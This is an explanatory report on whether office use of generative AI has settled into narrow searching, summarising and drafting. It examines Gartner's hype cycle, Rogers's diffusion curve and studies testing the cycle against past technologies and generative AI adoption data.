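# The plateau of productivity and the narrow use of generative AI at work

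## Background: expectations, adoption and depth of use

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request in ordinary language. Office workers have had easy access to it since late 2022. According to a common account, they start with high expectations and try it on everything, then lose their excitement and settle into steady but modest use: looking things up, shortening long documents and getting help with first drafts. People who describe this pattern often use terms from the "hype cycle" of Gartner, a research and advisory company. The cycle is a five-phase curve of expectations about a new technology, and its last phase is the "plateau of productivity".

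That account combines three claims: expectations of a new tool rise and fall, use then levels off, and the use that remains is narrow. Narrow use means that people use the tool regularly but only for a few kinds of task, and still do most of the work themselves. People tend to accept or reject all three claims together, but each needs its own evidence because any of them could be true while the others are false.

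### From chatbots to agents

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that replies in text to typed questions and instructions. The user can then follow up. The replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This is why a chatbot can write fluently on almost any subject, and also why its answers are sometimes wrong.

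Early chatbots had little to work with beyond what the user typed or pasted in. During 2023, software companies began putting the same kind of model inside programs that offices already used. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, a worker can ask for a summary of an email thread or a meeting without copying anything into a chatbot. The next development was agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps by themselves, using tools such as files, browsers or company software.

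Agents were slower to appear in ordinary office use. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied records up to March 2026 from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The package increasingly included Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but ChatGPT itself accounted for the overwhelming majority of the use they observed. Studies of AI in office work from those years are therefore mostly about people using chatbots.

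Ruth, a hypothetical worker who looks after grants at a charity, might use generative AI to search, summarise and draft. When she searches, she asks which of two funds accepts applications from small organisations and gets a sentence or two instead of a web search's page of links. When she summarises, she uploads forty pages of guidance and asks for the eligibility rules on one page. When she drafts, she supplies her notes, asks for a 300-word statement of need, then cuts half of what comes back and corrects a figure. Each time, the tool helps with one step of the application, which is still her job.

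In task replacement, by contrast, Ruth tells an agent to prepare the quarterly report to a funder. The agent opens the spending spreadsheet, the project files and last quarter's report, writes the new report and fills in the funder's form. Ruth only sets the goal and checks the result.

Ruth's day is similar to what public servants describe. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) draws on a survey across several countries, in which public servants used generative AI most for internal office tasks. Use for reading, writing and editing documents was high across all professions. Staff in social welfare and housing used generative AI little overall, but many of them used it for meeting minutes.

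It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an AI system is helping with work or doing it. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, classifies the user's goal separately from the AI system's action. When an electrician asks why a circuit breaker keeps tripping, the goal is to repair a circuit, but the AI system's action is to explain. When an analyst asks for a commentary on the monthly figures, the goal and the action are both to write the commentary. The results suggest that AI plays a more assistive role in occupations with a lot of physical work, such as food preparation and repair, and may perform more of the tasks directly in media and financial operations. Even when an AI system performs an activity within a conversation, it has not necessarily replaced a task, since the user may rewrite the output.

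### Expectations, adoption, breadth and depth

Expectations are beliefs about what a tool will do. In January Ruth hears a conference talk and expects that within a year AI will write her applications from start to finish. In April a chatbot invents a statistic about child poverty in her town, and she tells her colleagues that AI is oversold. Her expectations have risen and fallen, but we still know almost nothing about how much she uses the tool.

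The adoption rate is the share of a defined group that uses a tool at all. If the charity has twenty staff and twelve of them use generative AI, its adoption rate is 60 percent. Ruth counts as one of the twelve whether she opens the chatbot every hour or twice a month.

Measured rates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau's regular business survey used to ask whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 it has asked whether they use it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements could therefore switch its answer from "no" to "yes" without changing how it uses AI.

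The adoption rate also depends on whether the group measured is everyone in an office or only the people who do a particular task. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use the narrower group. They show American workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation, ask which ones they do, and then ask which ones they regularly use generative AI for. The adoption rate for a task is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it. If five people at Ruth's charity take minutes and four of them use AI to do so, the rate for minutes is 80 percent, while the rate for all staff is 60 percent.

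Breadth of use is the number of different tasks for which a person or firm uses the tool. If Ruth's job consists of ten tasks and she uses AI for three of them (reading guidance, drafting applications and writing up minutes), her breadth is three. For firms, researchers can count business functions, such as sales or accounting, instead of tasks.

Depth of use is how much of a given task is done with the tool, from a quick question to the whole task (task replacement). If Ruth asks only about the word limit, her use on that application is shallow. If she asks for a draft of every section and then reworks them, her use is much deeper. Depth can vary by task, so the same person may use the tool for nearly all of one task and little or none of another. Ruth might let an assistant produce the minutes from a recording and check only the names, while doing the whole budget by hand.

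These quantities can change independently. A year later Ruth is still one of twelve users and still uses AI for the same three tasks, but an agent now assembles her applications from the project files and she only checks them. The adoption rate and her breadth have not changed, but her work has changed a great deal. If she had instead added five tasks and asked one quick question about each, her breadth would have risen from three to eight, but her depth would hardly have changed.

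Depth is the hardest of these to measure, and many data sets contain nothing on it. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) relies on a 2024 European survey that asks workers whether they use AI at work, but not how often or how thoroughly. The volume of use is a slightly better measure. Chatterji and colleagues found that among firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025, the amount of text it generated rose nearly fourfold by March 2026. However, the total does not show whether the growth came from more staff using it, more tasks, longer answers or deeper use.

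Bick and colleagues describe American adoption of generative AI as "widespread but shallow", meaning that workers use it across many occupations and tasks, but that within most of them fewer than half of the workers do. "Shallow" here refers to how many people use the tool, rather than how deeply each person uses it. If four people in an office of ten handed entire reports over to AI and the other six never used it, adoption would be shallow in this sense, even though the four were using it very deeply.

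### Rogers's diffusion curve

The standard picture of how a new tool spreads comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) writes that the cumulative number of adopters usually traces an S over time. A few innovators start, and others follow after hearing about their experience. Each year brings more new adopters than the last, until few people remain who have not adopted and the curve flattens. His main example is hybrid seed corn in Iowa, which became available in 1928. The rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied its spread by interviewing 259 farmers in 1941. Only 10 percent of the farmers had adopted the seed by 1933, 40 percent had by 1936, and all but two had by 1941.

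The curve shows how many farmers had adopted hybrid seed, but not how many acres they planted with it. The average farmer in the study started with a small trial plot, usually of about an acre, and took another three or four years to decide to plant all his corn land with hybrid seed. His use could deepen during those years without changing the number of adopters. A study of doctors in Illinois, which Rogers also uses, found the same gap between using something and relying on it. When a new antibiotic had finished spreading, 70 percent of the doctors were prescribing it, but only 22 percent had given up the two older drugs of the same family.

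In the preface to his book's third edition, Rogers (1983) wrote that researchers had concentrated more on the decision to adopt than on what people did afterwards. He also discussed "re-invention", where users change an innovation as they put it to work. In one national survey of American schools that had adopted new educational programmes, 56 percent had put only selected parts of them into practice. He expected more re-invention with general tools that have many possible applications, and gave the computer as an example. Generative AI fits that description at least as well, so two "adopters" may use it in very different ways.

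Rogers defines adoption as a decision to make "full use" of an innovation, and the "rate of adoption" as the speed at which it spreads. Surveys of generative AI, however, generally count any use, so their adoption rate is the share of people who use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym once a week is an adopter in such a survey, but arguably not under Rogers's definition.

Adoption also depends on who makes the decision. Rogers gives the example of seat belts, which a 1966 federal law required in all new American cars, though drivers still decided whether to fasten them. Office software is often similar, in that an employer can buy an AI assistant for every worker in a day, but each worker then decides whether and how to use it.

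### How the three claims come apart

Adoption of a technology can level off even when adopters use it extensively, as happened with hybrid corn. Adoption stopped rising because almost every farmer had adopted it, and the typical farmer ended up planting all his corn land with the new seed.

Narrow use can also come before adoption levels off. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. At the time, the Bureau's survey still pointed to rising adoption over the next six months. Narrow use may be where these firms settle or just an early stage, and data from a single point in time cannot show which.

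Expectations are even less closely tied to use. A tool can reach full use without a burst of excitement beforehand. In Rogers's account, an English sea captain showed in 1601 that lemon juice prevented scurvy, and a naval physician confirmed the value of citrus in 1747 to little notice. The British Navy didn't adopt it until 1795, when scurvy disappeared from the fleet. Disappointment doesn't necessarily reduce use either. After the invented statistic in April, Ruth might stop asking the chatbot for facts, find that it is good at shortening documents, and use it more than she did when she admired it. A survey of disillusioned managers is therefore weak evidence about how their staff use AI, even though it is good evidence about expectations.

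### Two meanings of "plateau"

In Gartner's model, the plateau of productivity is the phase in which a technology has demonstrated its benefits and mainstream adoption begins. Expectations have levelled off by then, but the share of people using the technology may still be rising steeply. A technology can therefore be on Gartner's plateau and on the steep part of Rogers's adoption curve at the same time.

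When people say that someone's use of AI has plateaued, they usually mean that the person has stopped finding new tasks for it and does the same few things in the same way month after month. This is separate from Gartner's plateau of productivity, which describes the technology as a whole. A worker could stop finding new uses within eight weeks of first opening a chatbot, while generative AI was still at the height of its hype, or keep extending her use for years after Gartner had placed the technology on its plateau.

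Totals are a poor guide to whether individual users have plateaued. Total use would keep growing if new users kept arriving, even if every existing user had settled into a fixed routine. A flat adoption rate can also hide turnover. Rogers cites a study of Wisconsin farmers in which, in any given year, about as many people dropped an innovation as adopted it for the first time. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to find out whether their use has settled.

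Gartner's label also doesn't indicate how many kinds of task people use the technology for. If an assistant reliably saves Ruth an hour a week on meeting minutes and she uses it for nothing else, she gets a real benefit from narrow use.

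## Gartner's hype cycle and what it means by a plateau of productivity

The idea behind Gartner's curve appeared in print three years before Gartner used it. In September 1992 Howard Fosdick, an industry analyst, published *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* in *Enterprise Systems Journal*, a trade magazine for people who ran corporate computer departments. Fosdick (1992) drew two curves for a technology that succeeds. One shows how useful it is to computer departments over time. The other shows how much publicity it gets, which he suggested measuring by press articles, conferences, analysts' talks and vendors' advertisements. Publicity peaks first, and the press has mostly lost interest by the time thousands of companies rely on the technology every day.

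One of Fosdick's examples is DB2, a database program that IBM announced in 1983 and released in 1985. It became usable with a version from 1987 and dominated its market by 1990, but the press covered it most between 1983 and 1985. Fosdick admitted that he could not verify his curves with numbers. He explained them largely by financial incentives: magazines need headlines, vendors need to sound up to date, and conference organisers would pay him well to talk about trends but not about how to use DB2.

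Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, introduced the hype cycle in a 1995 report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". According to David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain promotion, she adapted Fosdick's graph and his phrase "hype phase". Fosdick has complained that Gartner often used the idea without crediting him. In an interview for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Fenn's colleague Mark Raskino said the idea came from Fenn noticing that new technologies would attract interest and press coverage, fade, often disappear, and then reappear a year or two later. Both accounts could be true. Gartner's main addition to Fosdick's graph is the second rise, since his curve shows publicity falling away as a technology becomes useful.

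Eight years later, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gave Gartner's fullest early explanation of the idea. In 2008 Fenn and Raskino expanded it into a book, *Mastering the Hype Cycle*, which also advises companies on when to adopt a new technology. Gartner's current material gives the same basic advice as the 2003 paper, that a company shouldn't buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or dismiss one just because it has disappointed people.

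### The five phases

Linden and Fenn describe each phase by what is happening in the market. The first is the technology trigger, an event such as a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release that gets the industry talking. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist, with no usable product for sale.

As a technology rises to the peak of inflated expectations, journalists explain it and speculate about its effects. The first products are expensive and tend to be either very specialised or very hard to use. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, for example, although Linden and Fenn expected its chip to eventually cost about $5. A few aggressive companies run pilots. At the peak, small vendors crowd into the market and many more companies ask how the technology might fit their plans, but most take no action yet.

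Customers then push the early products to their limits, some trials fail in public, and the press turns negative. In the trough of disillusionment, coverage shrinks to a few cautionary tales while vendors merge or go out of business. The survivors keep improving their products, and some early adopters already benefit. Linden and Fenn estimate that less than 5 percent of the potential market has adopted the technology at this stage, so most of the companies that heard the promises and then the bad news have never used it.

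The slope of enlightenment begins as a wider range of companies learn what the technology is good for. Vendors release second- and third-generation products, with better tools and methods for using them. Gartner sorts companies into types A, B and C by how much risk they accept. At this stage, the aggressive type A companies are fairly comfortable adopting the technology, the moderate type B companies start pilots, and the conservative type C companies stay wary.

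The plateau of productivity begins when roughly 30 percent of the target audience has adopted or is adopting the technology. Buyers accept that the benefits are real, products increasingly work out of the box, and most type B companies adopt, followed by type C. Linden and Fenn place the steepest part of the adoption curve in this phase, when up to 70 percent of the audience has yet to adopt. Their hype cycle ends at the start of the plateau. After that, the hype usually disappears, and only a few specialist magazines still cover the technology.

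*The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) compares Gartner's curve with Rogers's S-curve and concludes that the most significant parts of Gartner's curve come before the S-curve begins. Rogers's model is of little use until somebody has adopted the innovation. Gartner's covers that earlier period, but it has to rely on expectations, which are much harder to measure than purchases.

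### How the curve is built

Gartner has changed what the height of the curve represents. The vertical axis on the 2003 chart is labelled "visibility". Raskino told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues later concluded that visibility was only a symptom, so they relabelled the axis "expectations", meaning people's belief in the future value of the innovation. A technology that everyone is mocking, for example, is highly visible, but few people expect much of it. Shi and Herniman count this ambiguity among the model's weaknesses.

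The hype cycle's shape is the sum of two curves. According to Ribbonfarm's *Mastering the Hype Cycle by Fenn and Raskino* (2008), a blog review of the book, the first is a bell-shaped wave and the second is an S-curve that starts later. The wave represents enthusiasm. Accounts differ on what the S-curve represents. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2018), in *Hype Cycle Dynamics*, take it to be the technology's maturity and technical performance, while Raskino described it as how far the technology has spread.

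Expectations at time t are E(t) = H(t) + M(t), where H is enthusiasm and M is maturity. Suppose H is 10 and M is 1 at the peak of excitement, so E is 11. Two years later H has dropped to 1 and M has risen to 2, so E is 3, the trough. Some years after that, H is zero and M has levelled off at 7, so E has risen to 7 and stays there. If M had already reached 7 after two years, E would have gone from 11 to 8 to 7 without a trough. On this account, the trough exists because enthusiasm fades before the technology is ready, and the height of the plateau is the level at which the S-curve of maturity flattens.

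Fenn and Raskino attribute the wave of enthusiasm to three human tendencies. People are attracted to novelty and like to tell others about it. They become keener when those around them are keen. When they have to decide with little information, they use mental shortcuts, such as assuming that something everyone is talking about must be important.

Ribbonfarm's reviewer thought the book's explanation of the curve as the sum of two others was too hasty, because it didn't show why the underlying forces should produce those shapes. Fenn replied in a comment under the review that a damped oscillation, a swing that gets smaller as it settles, was probably close, but that she and Raskino had not found a single equation for the curve.

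Hashemi and colleagues later proposed a mechanism for the wave. In their model, technology experts add opinions about an innovation to a common pool, and investors judge the innovation by the number of opinions in the pool. Every opinion starts out enthusiastic, but the longer it has been in the pool, the more likely it is to turn sceptical, because flaws take time to discover. Experts who draw an enthusiastic opinion from the pool put a new one back, while those who draw a sceptical opinion leave for good and take it with them. The pool therefore grows until the flaws are discovered and then shrinks. The delay in gathering information is enough to produce a peak and a fall, even if nobody is gullible. The model does not include people who use the technology at work.

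### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs on the curve, weighing how much hype surrounds it against how mature it is. They rely more on hype in the early phases, when there is little else to go on, and more on evidence of performance and adoption later. Raskino mentioned stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries as inputs. No published formula turns these inputs into a position, so outsiders cannot recalculate it, and each position is best read as the analysts' informed opinion.

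Gartner publishes about ninety hype cycles a year for different industries and fields, and the same technology can be in different phases on different charts. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought that speech recognition in call centres might be on the slope of enlightenment while speech recognition on desktop computers was still in the trough.

Analysts also estimate how long a technology will take to reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn give three speeds:

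- Fast-track technologies take two to four years. They tend to be valuable and simple to use, run on equipment that companies already have, and move quickly from consumers to offices.
- Normal technologies take five to eight years.
- Long-fuse technologies take one or two decades. They may need new infrastructure, scarce skills or major changes to how a business works, and some inspire a science-fiction fascination far ahead of what they can do.

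Gartner has since given quite different figures. Raskino told The Irish Times that a cycle could last 10 to 30 years, but Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese-language abstract of its 2025 hype cycle for AI, gives three to five years as common. It is hard to predict how fast generative AI will move through the cycle. Chatbots are simple to use and moved quickly from consumers to offices, which are fast-track signs. Handing whole tasks to agents may require a company to reorganise its work, which is a long-fuse sign, and Linden and Fenn named artificial intelligence as a long-fuse technology.

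### The exceptions Gartner allows

Linden and Fenn describe several ways that technologies can depart from the curve. Fast-track technologies can skip the peak and the trough. Instant messaging and text messaging matured with so little fanfare that many companies did not notice.

"Phoenix" technologies repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disappointment, usually because they develop slowly and have basic problems of method. Linden and Fenn included artificial intelligence and "intelligent agents" among their examples more than twenty years before the present interest in agents. "Ghost" technologies, such as interactive television, basically work but do not attract enough users or have a strong enough business case. They can stay in the trough for a long time.

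A technology can also become embedded, meaning it survives as a feature of other products and people stop thinking of it as separate. Other technologies become extinct before they reach the plateau, typically because a competitor overtakes them, as digital high-definition television overtook the analogue version.

These exceptions are common. Raskino estimated that about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually reach the plateau, while the rest get stuck along the way. A technology in the trough may therefore never recover. Gerard objects that promoters of failing technologies treat the curve as a promise of recovery when they have no evidence that their technology will recover. The exceptions also make the model hard to refute, because one of its categories will always fit a technology that rises, falls, vanishes, returns or skips a phase.

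### High plateaus, niches and individual habits

Linden and Fenn write in their 2003 report that the final height of the plateau varies according to whether a technology is broadly applicable or benefits only a niche market. Hashemi and colleagues similarly say that the height depends on the quality of the technology and the size of its market. A technology can therefore reach the plateau with a very large role in the economy or a very small one, so reaching it would not in itself show that people had settled on a few modest uses of generative AI.

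In the second passage, Linden and Fenn explain that a technology's audience may grow beyond what its makers intended or shrink until only niche applications remain. Their example of shrinking is 1980s artificial intelligence, including expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They add that such technologies may re-emerge from their niches.

According to Fosdick, a series of articles in *Fortune* magazine in the mid-1980s predicted that expert systems would transform commercial computing by 1990, and industry analysts said that traditional programmers would be obsolete within a decade. Instead, companies used expert systems as one more tool for developing software. They adopted them widely only once the systems ran on ordinary company computers and could exchange work with programs written in COBOL, the standard business programming language. Fosdick called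 the result a "useful niche technology". Raskino described a similar narrowing for RFID, the radio tags that identify objects at a distance. Early enthusiasts claimed a huge variety of uses, but the actual applications were narrower, such as tracking products in warehouses and shops.

These cases show that Gartner's model allows for a modest outcome after grand predictions. However, a niche in this sense is a small market, and use within a small market can be very deep. A bank that let an expert system decide every small loan application would have handed over a whole task, even if few other banks did the same. Conversely, a technology could have a high plateau while each person's use of it stayed narrow.

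The phases of Gartner's hype cycle describe how journalists, investors, vendors and companies behave, so they explain almost nothing about how a person forms habits. The prediction that workers will settle into using generative AI for searching, summarising and drafting therefore needs a separate argument about workers.

Fenn and Raskino allow for use to keep changing after the plateau. In *Future Cycles*, the eleventh chapter of their book, they tell line managers that an innovation that has reached the plateau inside an organisation will still need someone to oversee its use, refinement and evolution. They also extend the curve beyond the plateau, through what Ribbonfarm's review calls a "swamp of diminishing returns", to gradual obsolescence.

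### Where Gartner has placed generative AI and agents

Gartner first placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations on its hype cycle for emerging technologies in 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Gartner Hype Cycle places generative AI on the Peak of Inflated Expectations* (2023). Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told VentureBeat that the term covered many technologies, from the underlying models to tools for writing better instructions. The single dot on the chart therefore represented technologies that could mature at different speeds.

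In August 2024, Gartner (2024) placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle for AI in finance. It advised finance leaders to temper their expectations and said the hype was likely to lead to disillusionment.

Gartner's 2025 hype cycle for AI placed generative AI in the trough. Jikguard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report* (2025), a reposted news report, adds that Gartner expected it to reach the plateau in about two to five years, which would be between 2027 and 2030. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an undated talk, also places generative AI past the peak, under the heading "Generative AI in the Trough".

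Gartner's figures from that time may explain why it placed generative AI in the trough. BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025) reported that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in the previous year, but fewer than 30 percent of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the return on that spending. The satisfaction figure is secondhand, since it comes from AI leaders rather than the chief executives themselves.

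In 2026, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* introduced a separate hype cycle for agentic AI, the industry's term for agents and the systems built around them. *2027年最重要的AI趋势* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the first edition, published in April, put agentic AI at the peak of inflated expectations.

That position does not fit the adoption figures in the 2003 report very well. Gartner (2026) puts the share of organisations that have deployed agents at 17 percent, whereas Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at the peak and often much less than 5 percent even at the start of the slope. The comparison is rough, because an organisation with one small agent counts as having deployed them. Still, it suggests that the old thresholds are a poor guide to where Gartner's analysts now place a technology, and that readers cannot tell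 from "peak" or "trough" how many organisations use it.

Gartner's public summary of its 2026 cycle for AI, published on 1 October, does not place generative AI in a phase. It describes companies as becoming less concerned about what the models can do and more concerned about whether applications built on them are reliable and worth the money.

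## Tests of the hype cycle against past technologies and generative AI

Outsiders cannot recalculate Gartner's placements, but they can test the curve as a whole. They can measure how much attention a technology gets each year and look for a rise, a fall and a recovery. They can also follow technologies through successive Gartner charts to see whether each one passes through the phases in the expected time. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) did both in *The hype cycle model*, a review of the research on Gartner's curve.

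### Few clear cycles, and slow ones

Dedehayir and Steinert re-examined 23 patterns that earlier researchers had published. Those researchers had seen a full hype cycle in nine of them (39 percent), but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four (17 percent).

Both groups were judging the same patterns, so their disagreement is as informative as the low total. Suppose the press runs 20 articles about a technology in one year, then 200, then 60, then 80. Someone who expects a hype cycle will see the rise to 80 as a recovery, while someone else will see it as ordinary variation. Without an agreed rule for how large a recovery must be, the number of cycles depends partly on who is counting. The share among technologies in general may be even lower than four in 23, since researchers who study hype probably choose technologies that were known for it.

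Gartner's own reports did little better. Dedehayir and Steinert followed 46 energy technologies through the reports of 2003 to 2009 and calculated how fast they moved along the curve. Technologies that Gartner calls normal take five to eight years to pass through the five phases, or 0.625 to one phase a year. The energy technologies averaged 0.23 phases a year, and at that rate all five phases would take about 22 years.

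The first and last reports are only six years apart, so nobody observed a technology for the full 22 years. At 0.23 phases a year, a technology would have moved less than a phase and a half in that time. The average could also combine very different rates. If half the technologies moved at 0.46 phases a year and the other half did not move at all, the average would still be 0.23, but half would never reach the plateau.

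Gartner can also partly defend the model, because Linden and Fenn allow one or two decades for "long-fuse" technologies. They list a need for new infrastructure as a sign of such a technology, and energy technologies often have that need. One or two decades works out at 0.25 to 0.5 phases a year, so the energy technologies were only slightly slower than the slowest speed Gartner allows. According to The Irish Times, Gartner's Mark Raskino has said that customer relationship management, the practice of tracking every contact with a customer in one system, spent about 20 years in the cycle before it became normal in business. But this defence makes the model hard to test, because almost no timetable would count against it if a technology can take anywhere from two to thirty years.

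### Adding two unlike curves

Dedehayir and Steinert also object that Gartner builds the curve by adding a wave of enthusiasm to an S-curve of maturity. The two have no common unit. For example, if enthusiasm is measured by the number of press articles and maturity by how well the product works, their sum is meaningless.

Whether there is a trough can depend on the choice of units. In the earlier worked example, enthusiasm went from 10 to 1 to 0 while maturity went from 1 to 2 to 7, so the total fell from 11 to 3 and then rose to 7. If the same technology's maturity is scored out of 100 instead of 10, it goes from 10 to 20 to 70, and the total rises from 20 to 21 to 70 without a trough.

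They also complain that Gartner has not defined the vertical axis. Relabelling it from "visibility" to "expectations" did not help much, because Gartner did not specify how to measure expectations either. A researcher who counts newspaper articles may draw a different curve from one who counts investors' money, even for the same technology in the same years.

### When the press loses interest

Many studies measure hype by counting newspaper articles, because these are the easiest thing to count. The history of stationary fuel cells, which use hydrogen to supply buildings with heat and electricity, shows how misleading those counts can be. *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments* (Konrad and Ruef, 2007) tracked coverage of the technology in German-language newspapers and magazines between 1993 and 2006. Press attention peaked around 2001 and then fell sharply.

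Development work continued, although at least one industrial consortium dissolved. Manufacturers such as Baxi and Hexis went on to run field tests. Conference series kept going, and the German government and several federal states still funded research.

In their analysis of this case, Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard explain the contrast by distinguishing between levels of expectation. People became less optimistic about the technology and expected fuel cell heating to reach the market later than they had before. But their broader reasons for wanting it, such as protecting the climate and securing the energy supply, remained as strong. The hype had also produced research networks, committees and funding programmes that continued after newspaper coverage fell. A fall in media attention therefore does not show that every expectation has fallen, or that people have stopped working on the technology.

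In *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found that some kinds of organisations were more sensitive than others to changes in expectations. Companies are likely to differ in the same way when they read bad news about AI.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles*. These superconductors carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier ones. The researchers chose cases that differed in the type of technology and the setting where people would apply it. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that a field's ability to survive disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. All three technologies had been hyped, so the comparison suggests that even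 hyped technologies don't follow a standard pattern.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist who had earlier worked at Netscape and VMware, looked for a review of Gartner's old hype cycle charts, found none, and did one himself. His article, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), begins with the first chart, from 1995. Some of the technologies on it, such as object-oriented programming, became commonplace, while others, such as "emergent computing", disappeared. Speech recognition looked nearly ready but took decades more.

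Mullany went through all seventeen emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016. The blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". Gerard also quotes his view that people believed in the curve because of two errors of memory. Hindsight bias leads them to remember their past predictions as better than they were. Survivorship bias leads them to remember the technologies that succeeded, because those are still around.

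In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) extended Mullany's work using Gartner's placements and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

These two estimates show how survivorship bias works. Suppose they apply to the same 100 technologies. If 20 complete the cycle, and those 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then 50 fell into it and 30 stayed there. Twenty years later, an office worker can name several technologies that recovered, because she uses them every day, but she has forgotten most of the 30 that didn't. She therefore believes that nearly every technology recovers from the trough, when only 40 percent did.

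The other 50 technologies in this example never had a trough. Some real technologies without a trough became very important. The Economist names cloud computing, which spread without euphoria or a bust, and thinks solar power is doing much the same. Social media also kept gaining users, even though companies such as Myspace failed. The Economist lists Web3 (a proposed internet built on blockchains), 3D printers for the home and carbon nanotubes among the technologies that fell and had not recovered. Railways and the internet fit the curve. Investors in both lost a great deal of money, but the track and fibre-optic cable they had paid for later became useful.

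The figure of six in ten is probably too pessimistic. If a full cycle can take 22 years, a technology that entered the trough five years before the count has had little time to recover, and some of the apparent failures are just slow. Gartner's charts are also a poor source of data. Gerard points out that some technologies vanish from later editions without explanation, and that smartphones first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment, with no earlier peak. A missing technology may have failed, or Gartner may have renamed it or moved it to another chart.

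The history of AI shows that it can be a mistake to write a technology off. A list of failed technologies made in 2020 could reasonably have included AI. The Economist describes the excitement over an early chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s, the "AI winters" of the 1970s and 1990s, when interest and funding dried up, and a decline in research interest as late as 2020.

At least one study favours Gartner. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a 2020 analysis by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which went through all five stages before they became widely accepted. That result is hard to reconcile with The Economist's estimate that a fifth of technologies complete the cycle. The two may have drawn on different kinds of technology, since a list of those that eventually spread would leave out the failures. Truong, who is sympathetic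 to the curve, acknowledges that few studies have systematically validated it with real-time data. On balance, the evidence suggests that technologies follow several paths and that probably only a minority go through the full cycle.

### The curve as a teaching aid

Defenders of the hype cycle can accept most of this and say that it was never meant as a law. Gartner says clients use the charts to "get educated" about an emerging technology's promise in their industry. On this view, the curve can help managers resist buying a technology just because everyone is talking about it, even if many technologies take a different path.

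This defence works for the first half of the curve. Publicity usually arrives before a product is ready, as in Fosdick's example of DB2, and knowing this is useful to a manager whatever happens after the peak.

The second half is harder to defend, because it has led to advice that depends on recovery being likely. A commentary on the 2002 chart, published by the German magazine CIO, recommended that planners who had not yet looked at a potentially high-impact technology start evaluating it in the trough, on the grounds that most technologies emerge from it. If The Economist is right that most do not, the advice rests on a false premise.

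The advice may still be sensible because evaluating a technology is cheap compared with buying it. This makes the chart a safe reason to study a technology, but a dangerous reason to buy one. Suppose a company spends £5,000 on studying each of ten technologies in the trough, and four of them recover. It has spent £50,000 on an early look at four useful tools, which could be a bargain. If it instead spends £500,000 on installing each of the ten because the chart shows a recovery ahead, it loses £3 million on the six that never recover.

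The hype cycle can also mislead a cautious company. Cloud computing never fell into a trough, so a manager who waited for one before considering the technology would have waited indefinitely.

### Generative AI on the curve

Generative AI is a good test case because data on its use go back almost to the beginning. The table shows Gartner's placements alongside two measures of use. The worker figures, from national surveys by Bick and colleagues, give the share of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The ChatGPT figures, from OpenAI, count people worldwide who use it in a given week for any purpose.

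| Year | Gartner's placement | US workers using generative AI for work | ChatGPT weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Generative AI at the peak (emerging technologies) | – | 100 million |
| 2024 | Generative AI at the peak (AI in finance) | About 33% (August) | – |
| 2025 | Generative AI in the trough (AI) | About 37% (August) | Over 800 million (October) |
| 2026 | Agentic AI at the peak; no phase given for generative AI in the public summary | – | 1.2 billion (September) |

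Use did not fall when Gartner moved generative AI into the trough. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by roughly 30 million a month between November 2023 and October 2025, and by roughly 36 million a month over the next eleven months. The share of workers using generative AI rose more slowly, by about four percentage points in a year, but two surveys are too few to show whether adoption at work was levelling off. Neither set of figures measures how many tasks people used AI for, or how much of each task they used it for.

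Observers disagreed about when the disappointment began. In August 2024 The Economist argued that AI was losing hype, citing a 10 percent drop in the share prices of Western AI firms since July and a US Census Bureau survey. In the survey, 5.1 percent of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 percent earlier that year. In September a commentary from the University of South Australia (2024) described AI as moving through "the period of disillusionment". Yet Gartner's finance chart from August still placed generative AI at the peak.

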